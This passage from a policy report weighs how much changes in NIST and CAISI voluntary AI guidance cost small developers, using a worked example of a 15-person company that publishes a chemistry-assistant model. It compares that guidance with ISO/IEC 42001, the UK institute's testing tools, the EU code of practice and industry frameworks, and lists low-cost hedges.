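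No study or survey seems to have measured how much changes in voluntary guidance cost small AI developers. The claim that they suffer most is plausible, and the investment research supports it indirectly, but the size of the effect is unknown.

The value of the guidance is just as uncertain. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST left it to future work to measure whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. Without that measurement, nobody can quantify what a developer loses when NIST deletes a passage.

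### A sound test stays sound

There is a strong case that these changes matter very little. A test for hijacking measures the same thing whoever runs the Commerce Department. The arithmetic in AI 800-3, the Center's report on the statistics of evaluation, would still be correct if NIST withdrew the report. A company that learned in 2025 to write a threat profile before training a model still knows how.

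Published versions of the guidance are also easy to keep. The website ComplexDiscovery hosts a copy of NIST's full 2023 framework, and the ACLU of Massachusetts has a copy of NIST's framework page from January 2025. US copyright generally doesn't cover federal employees' work, so a company can usually copy NIST's text into its own manual and adapt it.

Developers don't have to change anything when NIST revises its guidance, whereas a rewritten regulation gives companies a deadline. If NIST publishes an AI RMF 2.0, a developer can keep using version 1.0 if that suits its product better. This also weakens the argument for waiting. A security test that prevents $16,000 in losses is worth just as much whether or not NIST still recommends it, so a company that delays the test gains nothing and ships an untested product in the meantime.

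How a company uses a framework may matter more than which edition it uses. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) had a language model play four roles at a consumer lender, from the owner of an AI system up to a senior executive. In each role, the model applied the AI RMF to awkward cases, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. A language model then scored the 120 answers.

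The simulated staff easily turned the framework into activities, but the value of those activities depended heavily on the role, because some roles had more power to get a problem corrected. The framework also suited a simple scoring model better than an assistant built on a language model. Simons and Broniatowski did not use real employees or compare firms of different sizes, so this is weak evidence about small companies. But small companies may have an advantage, because in a company of 15, the person who runs a test probably sits near the person who can stop the release.

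The case is convincing for technical method, but it doesn't extend to legal protection, since a saved copy of an old profile won't help much under a statute that refers to the most recent one. A document saved in 2025 also can't describe an attack invented in 2026, and a company with a saved copy has nobody to ask what a passage means or whether NIST still agrees with it.

### A 15-person company, February 2025 to December 2026

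Suppose a 15-person company fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model to help chemists plan experiments, and publishes the weights. In February 2025 it adopts AI RMF 1.0, its July 2024 generative AI profile, and the second draft of AI 800-1. The company relies most on the draft, which has a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

The hours below are assumptions, and fairly generous ones.

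| Date | Change | What the company did | Hours | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | Comments on AI 800-1 close, and no final version follows | Kept using the draft | 0 | No answer |
| June 2025 | The Center becomes CAISI | Corrected a name | 1 | Name only |
| July 2025 | The White House tells NIST to revise the AI RMF | Searched its records for affected passages | 6 | Work, then no answer |
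| July 2026 | NIST drafts templates for documenting AI | Compared them with its own documentation | 4 | Optional work |
| September 2026 | "AI" becomes "SI" | Added search terms | 1 | Name only |
| October 2026 | NIST and others publish practices for incidents with AI agents | Read them and set most aside | 4 | Optional work |
| November 2026 | NIST's taxonomy of attacks gets a new number and a new draft | Updated a reference and read the new attacks | 5 | New name, optional work |
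| November 2026 | The Center drafts guidance on measuring uplift | Compared it with AI 800-1 | 5 | Optional work |

That makes 26 hours. If someone also spent two hours a month looking for news, the total over 22 months would be 70 hours, or $7,000 at $100 an hour. This is about 0.14% of the time the 15 employees worked. In a working paper, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated that firms spent an average of 1.34% to 3.33% of wages on regulatory compliance between 2002 and 2014, at least nine times that percentage.

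Only the July 2025 instruction really required any work. The company searched its records, found two that might be affected, on energy use and on who took part in decisions, and left both as they were. By comparison, if it changed its base model twice and spent 60 hours retesting each time, keeping up with progress in AI took it 120 hours.

Some of the new documents weren't meant for this company. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes the October document as ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, which work on long tasks with little human supervision. The company's chemistry model answers questions and is not such an agent. In November, NIST listed an update to SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cyberattacks, as future work.

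NIST used to number its taxonomy of attacks AI 100-2, but the new draft is SP 2400-102, so the company had to correct the number in its records.

The questions that the guidance leaves unanswered are a bigger problem for the company. In June 2026 it is ready to publish a second model, and its tests suggest that the model is somewhat better than free alternatives at planning the synthesis of dangerous compounds. The draft of AI 800-1 sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the company can't decide whether to publish from the draft alone.

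A frontier laboratory with a testing agreement could raise a change in guidance with the Center's staff, but a smaller developer might have to hire a specialist. Hiring one for three days at $2,000 a day would cost $6,000, nearly as much as following federal news for 22 months.

A finished AI 800-1 might not have contained a limit either, so unstable guidance doesn't account for all of that $6,000. But with a finished version, the company would at least have known whether the government still considered the method adequate. If a university asks in December 2026 whether the model meets federal guidance on misuse, the company can only reply that it followed an unfinished draft.

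### Alternatives to federal guidance

Small developers can also use standards, tests and codes from other organizations. The table compares the main ones on the same five tests of dependability, as well as price and coverage of severe risks, such as AI help with chemical weapons.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | UK AI Security Institute | EU code of practice | Industry frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
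| Availability | On sale, with limits on copying | Open-source tools that anyone can keep | Free online | Often free to read |
| Stability | High | Tools change often, but old versions remain | Text fairly stable, surrounding law less so | Varies |
| Currency | Weak on agents | High | Fairly high | Often high |
| Independence | No single government controls it | Part of a British ministry | Outside experts drafted it for the European Commission | Some authors sell related services |
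| Recognition | Good with customers and in some state laws | Little legal weight | Strong in the EU, for companies with duties there | Depends on the customer |
| Price | Roughly 200 Swiss francs to read, often tens of thousands of dollars to certify | Free, plus computing and staff time | Free to read, expensive to follow in full | From free to expensive |
| Severe risks | Not specifically | Yes | Yes, in one chapter | Some |

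ISO/IEC 42001 is the first standard to consider for a company whose customers want proof, because an accredited outside auditor can certify that the company meets it. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives in the standard and reports that a certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits. Customers often have the leverage to ask for a certificate. In *Understanding How Startups Use AI* (2025), 83% of the startups surveyed trained their models on customers' data, and a customer who hands over data can reasonably want to see how the company manages it.

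The certificate covers the company's management, not its model. ISO leaves context, contracts or the law to define which risks are unacceptable, so the chemistry company could be certified and still not know whether to publish its model's weights. If certification cost $20,000 in the first year, that would be almost three times what the company spent on following federal changes. Certification is hard to justify unless a customer requires it.

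For testing, the UK AI Security Institute is the best substitute. It publishes Inspect, free software for running tests on language models, and supports a public collection of ready-made tests that includes multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry. These questions are a crude measure of what a model lets someone do in a laboratory, but they are an inexpensive way to find out whether more testing is necessary. The institute has also published principles for judging whether safeguards against misuse are good enough, which partly overlap with AI 800-1.

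The British institute is as subject to politics as the Center. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Center lost "safety" from its name four months later. Developers could still use Inspect after the British change. Because the code is open, they could keep using it even if a later government closed the institute, though they would have to maintain it themselves.

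The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has the most demanding material on severe risks. Its safety and security chapter covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. A company can sign the code to help show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act.

That chapter is for providers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes are those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. The chemistry company uses a tiny fraction of that. It can read the chapter for ideas, but it doesn't have the staff to follow all of it.

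EU law is binding, but its deadlines have also moved. Duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, were due to follow a year later. On May 7, 2026, less than three months before that date, negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Dhiman calls the law's demands "stable in kind but volatile in timing". A seller of hiring software that had rushed to be ready for August 2026 would have finished about sixteen months earlier than it needed to, though the work would still be useful.

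Industry frameworks tend to develop faster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, cites two: AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. The matrix is free and covers much of what a business customer would ask about. AIUC-1 also includes some requirements on catastrophic misuse, but the company behind it has a commercial interest in certification and insurance. For the six-person company with the email assistant, the quickest start may be the free list of top risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, since prompt injection ranks first on it.

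None of these replaces NIST completely. Dhiman sees ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the AI Act falling further behind agents and general-purpose models, so switching from one framework to another won't necessarily close the gap. The chemistry company would probably do best to keep its copy of AI 800-1 for the method, run its tests with the British tools and leave certification until someone asks for it.

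### Hedges and what they cost

The easiest precaution is to save a dated copy of each document with the records for a release, which takes less than an hour. Links are not enough, because the web version of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) has a notice that its pages may change when new versions appear.

A company can also check for changes less often. Checking quarterly instead of monthly would have cut the chemistry company's 44 hours of monitoring to about 14. But a company that checks quarterly might miss a chance to comment. NIST allowed 39 days for comments on the new taxonomy of attacks, which could easily fall between two quarterly checks. NIST's free email bulletins reduce that risk.

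Mapping each safeguard to two frameworks gives more protection, because if NIST drops a passage, the company can still cite an equivalent in the other framework. If the company has 40 safeguards and spends 15 minutes on each, the first version takes ten hours, and the company must review it whenever either framework changes. It can start from NIST's crosswalks, which are tables that match the AI RMF to other frameworks and standards.

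Frameworks matched in a crosswalk table are not necessarily interchangeable. Dhiman warns that these tables hide the differences between a law, a voluntary method and a standard that auditors can certify. The same security test record might serve for both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, but an ISO auditor will also want evidence that managers reviewed the result and acted on it.

Commenting on a draft, such as NIST's draft on uplift, takes a few hours and might lead to guidance that fits small companies better. One comment from a 15-person company may not count for much, so it makes sense to send it through a group such as the AI Alliance too.

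NIST's documentation templates may eventually depend less on the federal government. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST plans to hand the final draft to a standards organization. If that organization adopts it, the White House could no longer change the text directly by instructing NIST. However, the process can take years, and standards organizations often charge for the standards they publish.

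The company's most valuable hedge against a change in guidance, and its most expensive, is to write its own rule for when to withhold a model. For example, it might decide not to publish weights if the model beats the best free alternative by more than five percentage points on a set of hazardous chemistry questions, unless an outside chemist reviews the results and agrees that release is safe. Writing the rule might take the founders two days, and each review would cost several thousand dollars. The company would be choosing the five-point threshold itself, without support from any federal document, but employees would know before the tests began which result would stop the release.
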